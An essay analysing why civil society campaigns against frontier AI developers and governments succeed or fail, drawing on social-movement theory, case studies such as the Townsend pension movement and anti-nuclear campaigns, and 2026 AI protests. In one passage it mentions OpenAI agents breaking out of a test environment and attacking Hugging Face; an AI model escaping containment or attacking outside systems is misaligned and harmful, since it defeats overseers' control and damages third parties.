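# What makes civil society campaigns against frontier AI developers and governments succeed or fail

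## Who campaigns, what they demand, and what counts as success

Since 2023, protesters, advocacy organisations, employees, customers and local residents have tried to change how companies build advanced artificial intelligence. Some press frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others press the governments that could regulate them. A pressure campaign is organised, sustained action by people outside formal power who make a stated demand of a named company or public body. That company or body is the campaign's target, and any change it makes that fully or partly meets the demand is a concession.

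A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, when a developer runs data through specialised chips to produce the model. Researchers write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Few companies can do that, so training is an obvious target for campaigners. They want to constrain it for different reasons. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that marchers feared human extinction, and that one wanted no training of larger systems until people could do it safely. Others object mainly to the loss of jobs, to the use of water and power, or to a few companies making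 such decisions for everyone.

Civil society campaigning on frontier AI is new. In June 2025 Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that it saw only scattered fights over particular harms and no movement holding AI to account. Sixteen months later activists walked out across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

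### The campaigners

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a pause in frontier development. It had member groups in 17 countries by October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, and it bars its members from illegal activity, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI, which opposes building superintelligence, has used civil disobedience. An organiser from Stop the AI Race, a newer group, spoke outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the October walkout. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, called that walkout. In Britain, Pull the Plug had about 300 members by October and favours direct action such as interrupting industry dinners.

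The policy advocacy groups mostly try to influence legislators. ControlAI drafts bills and takes them to lawmakers in the United States and Britain. Encode, a US group founded by young people, backs state and federal AI bills. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. It also grades developers in a recurring AI Safety Index. This overlaps with the work of company watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which compares developers' safety promises with their actions.

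Employees work inside the companies that campaigns target but mostly lack the authority to change what those companies do. In July 2026, thousands of employees at several AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Boycotters cancel subscriptions and urge other customers to do the same. Residents who oppose a local data centre usually take their demand to a planning board or a utility regulator, and many have no view on frontier models.

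AI campaigners disagree about whether they belong to one movement. Transformer reported that AI safety advocates have long preferred to work inside laboratories and governments, and quoted the writer Anton Leicht's warning that a popular movement would "muddy the policy conversation". PauseAI US disagrees and welcomes anyone who accepts its proposed solution, whatever their reason for worrying.

### What they ask for

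The most useful way to compare demands is by how much they would burden the target. Disclosure demands are generally the least burdensome, but they vary widely. Labeling AI-generated output would burden a developer very little. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, wants a legal duty to post information on every training run to a public database that anyone could monitor in real time. A company guarding trade secrets would fight that hard.

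A safety rule goes further because it can delay or block a product. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 includes demands for testing before release, a mandatory off-switch and criminal penalties for some executives, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It also includes a demand to halt the race to superintelligence, so a single coalition can make one demand that is easy to meet and another that is very hard to meet. Anyone judging the coalition's success has to specify which demand they mean.

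Some campaigners ask a company or city to stop one use of AI. Google employees did this over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone warfare, and Google backed out, losing one contract but keeping its research programme. PauseAI asks for a halt to frontier training, which would stop the work that a developer's future products depend on. Its campaigners sometimes ask for less. At a London march in February 2026, they wanted chief executives to say publicly that they would support a pause.

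Bans on superintelligence are harder to rank by how much they demand of developers. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there is public agreement and broad scientific consensus on safety. *What is AI 'superintelligence'* (Kumar, 2025) describes the term as a system that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A British bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel in September 2026 instead covers a system that "could disempower state authorities". Under a definition like Sobel's, a developer could argue that nothing it is currently training qualifies, and the ban might then restrict it less this year than a pause would. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, sees the ban as the stronger demand, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing about the threat and that a ban can leave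 other AI development alone.

An international treaty is the most ambitious demand, because no single campaign target can grant it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, 2026).

On its *About Us* page, Pull the Plug makes its main demand, that the British government fund citizens' assemblies on AI, made up of ordinary people with expert advice, and carry out whatever the assemblies decide. This demand doesn't fit on this scale because the government could grant it in full and the assemblies could then vote for faster development.

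### A ladder of outcomes

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to define success. He studied 53 American groups that challenged the powerful between 1800 and 1945 and, according to Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), scored each on acceptance and new advantages. Acceptance means that the group's opponents come to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. New advantages are gains for the people on whose behalf the group acts, during the challenge or in its aftermath. Gamson called the four possible outcomes full response (both), co-optation (acceptance only), preemption (new advantages only) and collapse (neither). His use of "preemption" is unrelated to the word's usual meaning in American AI policy, which is a national law that stops states from making their own rules.

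The distinction is useful for AI because a developer can grant campaigners acceptance, inviting them to meetings for years, and still train the same models on the same schedule. It could also delay a model for reasons that campaigners have long urged while refusing to speak to them. Gamson's second measure is harder to apply. PauseAI acts on behalf of more or less everyone and seeks a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, so a visible change in what companies build has to serve as a proxy.

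Later scholars mostly stopped asking whether a movement succeeded. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, point out that a group with far-reaching goals can miss all of them and still win much for its constituents, and that a group can also do worse than fail by provoking a backlash. They prefer to split policymaking into stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping the content of a bill, passing it and implementing it. An older scheme by Paul Schumaker, described by Giugni, lists five: access, agenda, policy, output and impact. Both schemes suit governments, and with some adjustment for companies they give five levels of success.

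| Rung | Definition | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Coverage or public discussion of the demand increases | A Pull the Plug activist's speech at a London conference drew 153,000 Instagram likes |
| Access to decision-makers | Legislators, officials or executives meet campaigners or take up their proposals | ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties |
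| Formal commitment or law | The target binds itself by a published pledge, a contract, a regulation or a statute | Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access in September 2026 |
| Implementation | The target, or a regulator, spends staff and money on carrying out the commitment | Evaluators would have to hold that access and use it |
| Change in what is built or deployed | A model, use or facility is cancelled, delayed or different | Google left Project Maven |

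An introduced bill counts as access, which is well past public attention but short of law. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. In November 2026, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* still reported that the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

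Targets don't always go through these stages in order. A company can drop a product without ever making a pledge, and a legislature can pass a law that nobody enforces. Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on which stage is measured. Amenta and colleagues found that protest has most influence at the agenda stage and less later on, so a campaign will usually look more successful when judged by headlines and hearings than by its effect on models.

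### Why success is hard to attribute

Crediting a campaign with a concession requires showing that the target would not have made it otherwise. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose scheme Giugni reproduces, drew this problem as three overlapping circles representing a movement's claims, the effects of its actions, and the effects of outside events. Sometimes outside events alone deliver what the movement asked for, which looks to a bystander much like a victory for the movement.

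Giugni's example is Shell's 1995 plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell stations, particularly in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. This is among the clearest cases in the literature of a campaign changing a company's plans, but Giugni still would not rule out that a third party, such as a senior politician, had influenced the decision.

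AI cases are less clear-cut, and writers sympathetic to campaigns can get them wrong. The Waging Nonviolence article says that activists forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition by rallying around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, which followed a false match. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

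Sensible campaigners also choose targets they can beat, so a high success rate may reflect the choice of target more than the pressure applied. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one Seattle animal rights group, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and the fur trade. The campaigns had similar tactics, organisation and political context but different results, which suggests that the target matters. Researchers are also selective about which movements they study. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles covering 54 cases of movement influence and found at least one positive effect in 50 of the cases, but most of the cases came from a handful of the largest American movements. For labour, black civil rights and feminism, 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 for all other movements, including one that found a negative effect. PauseAI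 is far closer in size to the movements that scholars rarely study.

It is also hard to tell what caused a change when several groups and events coincide. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Around this time PauseAI was protesting in three European capitals, ControlAI was lobbying Congress and Sanders was threatening legislation. The sequence of events doesn't show which of these,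 if any, influenced the chief executives.

The events also enlarged the campaigns, which makes their influence even harder to judge. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The size of the movement and the willingness of companies to slow down would therefore have risen together even if the companies had never noticed the protesters.

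Companies give their own reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already called in June for a system that would let governments and developers pause together, citing the prospect of AI that improves itself. Earlier in the year, the company had loosened its 2023 pledge to halt dangerous work, citing a policy climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Anthropic did not mention protest in either explanation, but this is weak evidence that campaigners had no influence, since a company that credited them would be inviting more pressure.

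Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it and a 55% chance with a campaign. Fifteen percentage points is a large effect. Now imagine 100 identical legislatures, each with the campaign. The bill passes in 55 of them. In 40 it would have passed anyway, and in 15 the campaign made the difference. So even an observer who somehow knew both percentages, and saw the bill pass, should put only 15/55, or about 27%, on the campaign having been decisive. (This assumes that the campaign never sinks a bill that would otherwise have passed. If it sometimes does, it must rescue more than 15 bills to finish 15 ahead, and the 27% goes up.)

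In practice nobody knows the two percentages. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the campaign adds 15 points and that it adds nothing. Passage is 55/40, or 1.375, times as likely in the first case, so seeing the bill pass should raise the observer's confidence that the campaign works from 50% to about 58%. Seeing it fail should lower that confidence to about 43%, so a single vote is weak evidence either way. Distinguishing a 55% pass rate from a 40% one by ordinary statistical standards would take roughly 170 comparable bills with campaigns and another 170 without, and legislatures have voted on far fewer frontier AI bills than that. Counting wins can also mislead, because campaigners who backed only bills with an 80% chance of passing, and contributed nothing, would have a better record than the effective campaign in the example.

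With so few cases, the better evidence comes from records of how each decision was made. Amenta and colleagues would credit a movement if historical records show that it changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or manner of implementation. Legislatures make much of this evidence public through drafts, testimony and roll calls. A developer's equivalent records are internal messages and board papers, which outsiders seldom see unless a lawsuit or leak reveals them.

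## The models that explain campaign outcomes

Sociologists usually explain campaign outcomes with one of three theories: resource mobilisation, political opportunity or political mediation. They built all three mainly by studying movements that made demands of governments, so applying them to campaigns against frontier AI developers takes some care.

### Resource mobilisation

Scholars in the 1950s, with Nazism in mind, tended to treat protest movements as irrational outbursts by people with few other ties to society. The movements of the 1960s made that view hard to defend. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) recounts that one researcher found leaders of American student activist groups to be psychologically better adjusted than less active students. If activists were sensible people with a grievance, researchers had to explain how they managed to organise.

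Free riding makes it puzzling that people join campaigns at all. If a campaign made AI safer, people who took no part would benefit too, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who gave resource mobilisation theory its standard form in 1977, argued that grievances are common and that groups differ mainly in their ability to gather money, staff, members and organising skill. In this theory, resources let a group sustain its action, and sustained action wins concessions. The theory therefore predicts that, of two groups with similar demands, the one with more resources will win more.

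Some evidence supports this. Amenta and colleagues cite Gamson's finding that groups with a bureaucratic structure were more likely to win new advantages. They also cite a study of the American South that found that civil rights movements with varied leaders, several organisations and money from their own members gained more from policies after these passed. But they describe cases that count against the theory too. Asian American, Latino and American Indian groups made little effort to be included in the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules and benefited anyway, while white ethnic groups tried to be included and failed because of how policymakers saw them.

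The weakest step is the last one, from campaign to policy. Amenta and colleagues contrast it with chipping in for a pizza, where contributors get what they paid for. People who contribute to a campaign get only the campaign, and somebody else decides the policy. An organisation can even be good at recruiting and bad at persuading. The Townsend Plan, an American pension movement, gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but then could not present coherent testimony to Congress.

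### Political opportunity

Tarrow wrote in *National Politics and Collective Action* that the resource mobilisation approach left the connections between movements and politics obscure. Political opportunity theory was an attempt to explain them. Peter Eisinger used the idea in 1973 to explain why some American cities had extensive riots in the late 1960s and others did not. He found riots most likely in cities partly open to ordinary participation. Residents of very open cities had easier ways to be heard, and authorities in closed cities discouraged or repressed dissent before it grew.

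Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the American civil rights movement followed changes over time instead. The cotton economy collapsed, black families moved to northern cities, and lynchings declined. Organising became less dangerous, and black voters became more valuable to politicians. Meyer describes this as a case in which the same openings helped people both to mobilise and to win reforms.

In 1996 McAdam tried to settle which features of politics matter. Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, quote his list, which in plainer words consists of:

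- how open the political system is to outsiders (institutional openness, or the number of points at which they can influence a decision);
- how stable the alignments among elites are (unstable ones produce elite division, meaning open conflict among politicians, officials or firms);
- whether campaigners have elite allies, who support the demand and have authority, expertise, office or money;
- how able and willing the state is to use repression, which raises the cost of campaigning through arrests, prosecutions or surveillance.

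Together these make up the political opportunity structure, the features of a political system that campaigners don't control and that affect their chances. When one of these features improves, action becomes easier or more likely to succeed, people who already had a grievance act on it, and officials who are divided or short of support make concessions. Herbert Kitschelt used a version of this reasoning to compare anti-nuclear movements in four democracies. Victories against united elites in a closed system would count against the theory, as would openings from which campaigners gained nothing.

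The theory has a mixed record in tests. Meyer lists eleven studies that compared it with alternatives, of which five supported it, four didn't and two gave mixed results. Nine explain things like riots, membership or the number of organisations. Only two explain policy, and their findings conflict. One found that sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups to influence American cities, and the other found that formal political openings did less for women's suffrage than changing ideas about gender did.

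Jeff Goodwin tried a broader test in 2002. His team read 100 books on different movements and looked for McAdam's four conditions, each defined as an improvement, such as increasing access or diminishing repression. They found at least one in 59 of the books. Shrinking access was important in at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. The test is fairly weak, since the sample included cultural movements that made no political demands and the coders often disagreed. I'd still expect such a prominent theory to have done better.

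### Two objections to opportunity theory

William Gamson and David Meyer warned in 1996 that political opportunity was becoming a "sponge" that soaked up every aspect of a movement's surroundings. Goodwin and Jasper turned the warning into a dilemma. If opportunity means anything that helps people to act together, the theory that movements need it is true by definition. If it means only McAdam's four conditions, it can't explain most movements, and researchers end up adding to the list. The other contributors to the book in which McAdam proposed the four conditions added the state's legitimacy, its capacity to carry out policy and the international environment, among other things. One study of the US movement for peace in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting against his policies there.

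A related problem is hindsight. If Congress passes a strict frontier AI law in 2027, an analyst could easily name the openings, from the Hugging Face attack to the chief executives' calls for a slower pace. If Congress passes nothing, the same analyst could point to the White House's refusal to slow AI down and call the system closed. An explanation that fits either result explains little. Researchers can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count as an opening, but few do.

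Goodwin and Jasper also object that the theory treats choices as fixed structures. They note that the American federal government has far more capacity for repression than a century ago but is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers. They also argue that the theory suits movements of excluded groups confronting a state better than movements with other targets. That limitation matters here because many AI campaigners are educated professionals who target companies.

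Meyer accepts much of this but replies that analysts disagree partly because they are explaining different things. Someone comparing countries will look at constitutions and electoral rules, while someone following one movement for 20 years will look at shifting alliances. He wants researchers to state which outcome an opportunity is for, and to look for missed opportunities, when conditions were good and nobody acted. Ramos (2008), who studied Aboriginal mobilisation in Canada from 1951 to 2000, adds the question of whom an opportunity is for. I think this reply works, because specifying the outcome and the group makes opportunity theory testable. But it also splits the theory into smaller ones, and what held for civil rights may not hold for AI.

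The other objection, which matters more for judging whether campaigns work, is that the conditions that bring people onto the streets may not be the ones that get them what they want. Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached the widest audience when government policy was most hostile and the usual routes to influence were shut, which was also when they had the least chance of changing policy. When a president welcomed them to the White House, visible protest died down. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) analysed civil rights protest, the founding of organisations and policy change separately, and found that the results varied significantly with how opportunity was defined. Amenta and colleagues cite a study of women's suffrage which found that the movement had no effect in the states where it mobilised, and attributed this to conditions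 that were ripe for mobilising but not for exerting influence.

The jump in PauseAI's sign-ups in 2026 is good evidence that the summer's events helped it recruit, but much weaker evidence that the group was closer to achieving a pause.

### Political mediation

Edwin Amenta and his colleagues responded to these problems by asking which actions work in which settings, rather than looking for a tactic, form of organisation or political setting that always helps. In their theory, a movement first needs a fairly large number of committed people and a plausible claim. Its actions then have to change what politicians or officials expect to gain or lose. A legislator may see the movement as a source of votes, an agency may see it as support for its own mission, and either may fear a loss. Policy changes when such expectations lead them to help. The theory is called political mediation because the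 movement influences policy through these people.

Limited or symbolic protest should therefore be enough where the party in power is sympathetic and the relevant bureaucracy is professional and supportive. Where one or both are missing, campaigners need more assertive action, which Amenta and colleagues define as action that threatens something politicians value, usually their jobs. Examples include backing challengers, running candidates and putting a measure directly to voters. They argue that politicians are much more afraid of a movement that might remove them from office than of one that might occupy their offices. By this definition, a modest, polite campaign in a marginal district could be far more assertive than blocking the entrance to an AI company, even though the blockade is more disruptive.

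*What Drives Progressive Policy?* (Amenta and Elliott, 2019) argues that a movement wins policy when it is well mobilised, has at least one of three things (assertive action, a friendly party in power, or a strong bureaucracy), and works in a political system without serious democratic obstacles. In the American cases it studies, the obstacles were the denial of voting rights in the South and party machines that ran on patronage. Assertive action can therefore make up for the lack of a friendly government, but mobilisation and a working democracy are always required. A stricter version by Marco Giugni requires mobilisation, an ally in power and favourable public opinion all at once.

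The difference between this kind of claim and "every condition helps a little" is easy to miss. The invented example in the previous section had bills passing 40% of the time without a campaign and 55% with one. Suppose now that half of all legislatures are favourable and that campaigners are equally active in both kinds. At least two quite different worlds would produce those averages:

| Strong campaign? | Favourable conditions? | Chance of passing if each helps a little | Chance of passing if they work only together |
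|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 45% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% | 70% |

In the first world, a campaign adds 15 points everywhere. In the second, it adds 30 points in favourable legislatures and nothing elsewhere. A researcher who only compared places with and without campaigns would find 55% against 40% in both worlds. The difference matters to campaigners, though, because in the second world money spent in unfavourable legislatures is wasted. Political mediation is closer to the second world, except that assertive action can win in some of the unfavourable places.

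The published research fits the general idea that context matters. Amenta and colleagues found a positive movement effect in 50 cases, and in 47 of them the size of the effect depended on something else. The most common factor was which party held power, which mattered for 18 movements. I would not rely too heavily on the figure of 47, because it counts any kind of dependence, including on the mix of tactics. It provides little evidence about the specific rule on mild and assertive action.

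Amenta and colleagues also identify military matters, issues tied to a country's main political divisions, issues with a lot of money or power at stake, and issues on which the public already has very strong views as areas where movements rarely get far. Frontier AI has a great deal of money at stake and a growing military side, so a campaign to halt training starts with at least two of these disadvantages, more than a campaign for labelling does.

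### The Townsend pension movement

The most detailed test of political mediation uses the Townsend Plan, a movement that began in California in 1934. It demanded that the government pay $200 a month to almost every citizen over 60 who was not working. Congress rejected the proposal and passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, but the movement kept growing and had about 1.5 million members in some 8,000 local clubs by early 1936.

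The Act created Old Age Assistance, under which the federal government matched what each state paid to its elderly residents. Some states were far more generous than others. Researchers could therefore make a comparison about as close to an experiment as this field gets, between 48 state governments that faced the same movement in the same years under different political conditions.

Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, studied state pensions in the 1930s and 1940s and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. They ran regressions across states and years that controlled for other influences, including public opinion, and used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. With both methods, they found that the movement had influenced pensions directly and in the way political mediation predicts. Old-age spending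 rose where legislators endorsed by the movement held office, and senators' votes depended partly on the movement's electoral work. The Senate bill still failed. It would have paid $40 a month, about twice the average pension at the time.

Amenta and Elliott later re-ran the analysis with better measures. They adjusted each state's pension for its income and its share of elderly people, and looked separately at 1936–38 and 1947–49. They measured mobilisation in the first period by the number of Townsend clubs per congressional district, and assertive action by the share of a state's House delegation that had won in 1936 with a Townsend endorsement. Seventeen states counted as generous at the start. Four combinations of conditions accounted for most of them, and all four required the absence of democratic obstacles:

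| Other conditions in the combination | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong state bureaucracy, no assertive action | Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire |
| Strong state bureaucracy and Democratic control, without strong public support for generous pensions | Idaho, Utah, Washington |
| Many Townsend clubs and assertive action, without Democratic control | California, North Dakota, South Dakota |
| Assertive action and public support, without Democratic control | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon |

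Of the states that the analysis explained, about half became generous through ordinary politics and half through the movement. The movement's victories came where Democrats were not in control and campaigners had acted assertively, as the rule predicts. The other part of the rule has weaker support, because mobilisation doesn't appear in either of the first two combinations. Those states were generous whether or not they had many clubs, so mild action may have been enough there, or none may have been needed.

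There are other reasons for caution. Six conditions allow 64 combinations, and the 14 generous states that the analysis explained fall into 12 of them, so most of those 12 rest on a single state. The measure of public opinion comes from one 1938 poll of roughly 3,000 people, or about 60 per state. The analysis grouped Colorado with the strong-bureaucracy states, although the state's pension came from a ballot initiative by another pension group, and it left Kansas, Wyoming and Pennsylvania unexplained. Amenta, who did much to develop the theory, also led or co-wrote both tests. I still find the central result believable, mainly because two different methods and two sets of measures point the same way.

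By 1947–49, 11 of the 17 generous states were still generous, mostly those where the movement had stayed organised. The Townsend Plan never won the $200 it demanded, but Amenta's *When Movements Matter* credits it with the political push behind early old-age policy. The demand attracted elderly members, but opponents later used it to turn the public against the movement's more modest bills.

Amenta and colleagues think a movement probably needs five things together to win far-reaching national change in the United States: a favourable party balance, an issue already on the agenda, strong organisation, claims that seem credible to elites and the public, and a plausible way to punish opponents and help friends. In late 2026 a pause on frontier training was arguably on the agenda, since members of Congress had proposed something stronger. But the movement plainly lacked strong organisation.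 PauseAI was recruiting volunteers by the hundred, whereas the Townsend Plan had signed up more than 1% of American adults.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

*A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (Young and Schwartz, 2014) points out that work in this tradition usually assumes campaigners do best by pressing politicians directly. Many disputes over AI instead go straight to the company or agency that runs a system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies such disputes and is the closest thing to a test of these theories on AI, although it was not intended as one.

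The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. Removing duplicates and applying a first filter left 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people took concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable target, excluded manifestos and general online argument, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. This left 43 cases. One researcher coded all of them from news reports, official statements and court documents, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and they settled these by discussion.

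The researchers identified five factors that affected how disputes went:

- **Harm:** whether it was tangible and people could trace it to a particular organisation.
- **Coalition and visibility:** whether those affected had organised partners and public attention.
- **Cost and alternatives:** what giving way would cost the target, and whether it had a workable substitute.
- **Enforcement:** whether a court or regulator with authority over the target could make it comply.
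- **Framing:** how campaigners defined the problem, for instance as one person's bad luck or as part of a pattern.

Pi and colleagues conclude that a surplus of one factor can't make up for a shortage of another (the "only together" column of the table above). They also think the most important factor changes over time, from traceable harm early on to enforcement after a legal victory.

Four cases ended within the year they began. Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm that gave junior doctors almost none of its first Covid vaccines. The British government used one to set A-level exam grades in 2020. The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a chatbot that gave users harmful advice, and the South Korean company Scatter Lab ran one called Lee-Luda that produced harmful content. In each case the harm was immediate, it was obvious who was responsible, and the target could easily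 back down. The British government, for example, took only days to go back to teacher-assessed grades.

Three other campaigns had coalitions and publicity but stalled: the campaign against facial recognition on the São Paulo metro, the employee campaign against Google's Project Nimbus (a contract with the Israeli government), and the 2023 pause letter. Pi and colleagues say they stalled because the harms lay mostly in the future and the demands threatened the target's core interests. They suggest that campaigners in this position start by gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards.

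All three stalled campaigns faced both obstacles, so comparing them with the quick wins can't show which one mattered. Three other campaigns in the sample were also largely about future harm, yet succeeded within a year: San Francisco banned city use of facial recognition before it had become widespread there, Google left Project Maven, and residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a data centre that hadn't been built. This makes me think the bigger obstacle was how much the target had to give up. Google could drop Maven by giving up one contract, whereas its Nimbus contract barred it from withdrawing. If that's right, better evidence of danger may help a pause campaign less than hoped, because the target would still have to give up just as much.

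The sample can't settle the matter. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public sources and so probably missed quieter disputes. Their selection also favours abandoned systems, because one of their two academic sources collected cases in which institutions had *discontinued* an algorithm. The share of cases in which the target abandoned a system, 16 of 43, is therefore not a success rate. Disputes that ended quickly didn't always succeed either. The study's case table marks 13 as ending in the year they began, and three of those gained nothing. The three include the pause letter and a hunger strike against Anthropic, which are the sample's clearest attempts to make frontier developers slow down or stop. The table also has errors, such as listing wage lawsuits against McDonald's as finished within the year when the accompanying description has them still going on. Most importantly,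 the researchers derived the five factors from cases whose results they already knew, so the hindsight objection to opportunity theory applies to their list too.

Only two of McAdam's four conditions have a rough equivalent among the five factors:

| McAdam's condition | Closest factor in Pi and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional openness | Enforcement | Openness is about getting into a decision, enforcement about making the target obey it |
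| Stability of elite alignments | None | – |
| Elite allies | Coalition and visibility | Coalition partners may have no power of their own |
| Repression | None | The study treats blocking complaints as a tactic of the target |

Harm, cost and framing have no counterpart in McAdam's list, probably largely because he was describing a whole political system. Pi and colleagues were mostly describing one organisation deciding whether to give up one product or practice. The target's costs matter more to that decision than the state of the parties, and models of corporate response also start from those costs.

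Elite division may still matter for AI. The study's coding scheme had no field for who was in government or whether politicians and firms were fighting each other, so the researchers were unlikely to find an effect. They probably understate the value of allies too, because in 12 of the 43 cases they count a regulator or oversight body as one of the challengers, where McAdam would have called it an elite ally.

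## How open institutions are to campaigners

Institutional openness is the easiest of McAdam's four conditions to observe, because constitutions and legislative rules are public. The usual claim is that campaigners win more in more open political systems. The best-known version of this claim is in the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's comparison of anti-nuclear movements.

### Four anti-nuclear movements

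Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares movements in Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany. The comparison is useful because the movements had similar aims and similar kinds of activists, and faced very similar alliances of industry and officials. Kitschelt attributed their different results to how easily new demands enter each political system through parties, legislatures, agencies and courts, and to how well each state can carry out its decisions.

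| Country | Access for new demands | Capacity to carry out decisions | Campaigners' main approach | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Official channels | Better procedures and substantial policy change |
| United States | Open | Weak | Official channels | Better procedures, then deadlock |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Few new procedures, limited reform from above |
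| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Both | Few new procedures, deadlock |

In an open system, campaigners have good reason to testify, sue and work with parties. If the state is also strong, it can adopt a new energy policy and impose it. If the state is weak, it can't build its planned nuclear reactors over determined opposition or agree on an alternative, and this deadlock is a fairly good result for a movement that wants fewer reactors.

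France fits the scheme well. Dorothy Nelkin recounts in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* that French protest was as widespread and intense as elsewhere, but courts, parties and local governments gave it no way to influence policy, and the nuclear programme stayed on schedule. In West Germany, courts imposed a de facto moratorium until the government solved the problem of nuclear waste. After more than 50,000 people demonstrated against a planned waste site at Gorleben in 1979, the state's prime minister said he could not proceed. Sweden fits less well. Campaigners there had the support of a party in government and then got a referendum, but the option of building six more reactors narrowly won.

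Scholars also disagree about which countries were open. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, rates Germany as quite open because of its federalism and strong courts, and groups Sweden with the centralised states that have almost no regional access points. He objects that Kitschelt mixed formal rules with the balance of political forces at the time. These can differ, since a country can have many formal access points controlled by hostile people, or only a few controlled by sympathetic politicians.

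Access to the courts can help campaigners even when it doesn't bring a final victory. Kitschelt thought other writers had overrated litigation, since no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) nevertheless concludes that litigation was critical in changing national policy only in West Germany, of the four countries. Both can be right, because a court can delay a project for years without cancelling it.

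Kitschelt did not think that more access was always better. *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a Slovenian translation of his 1983 chapter, argues that demands achieve little unless a political system can also combine them into a winning coalition. Past some point, more unsorted demands make stable coalitions harder to form. He also expected governments to have particular trouble carrying out policies that challenge private firms with large resources, a description that fits frontier AI developers well.

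### A test on eighteen countries

Four cases are too few to test a theory with two variables, let alone rule out other theories. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb extended the comparison to 18 industrialised democracies. He estimated what share of each country's planned nuclear programme had been abandoned or shut down before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He scored openness on six features: the relationship between executive and legislature, federalism, a second chamber, referendums, judicial review and the number of parties.

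Across all 18 countries, openness had no significant relationship with the outcome. The five most successful movements were in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, five countries with fairly closed institutions. But in all of these except Austria, campaigners were trying to stop governments from introducing nuclear power. When Kolb removed those four countries, the relationship became significant. Movements did relatively well in Italy, West Germany, Switzerland and the United States, the most open of the remaining 14, and failed in countries such as France, Belgium and Japan.

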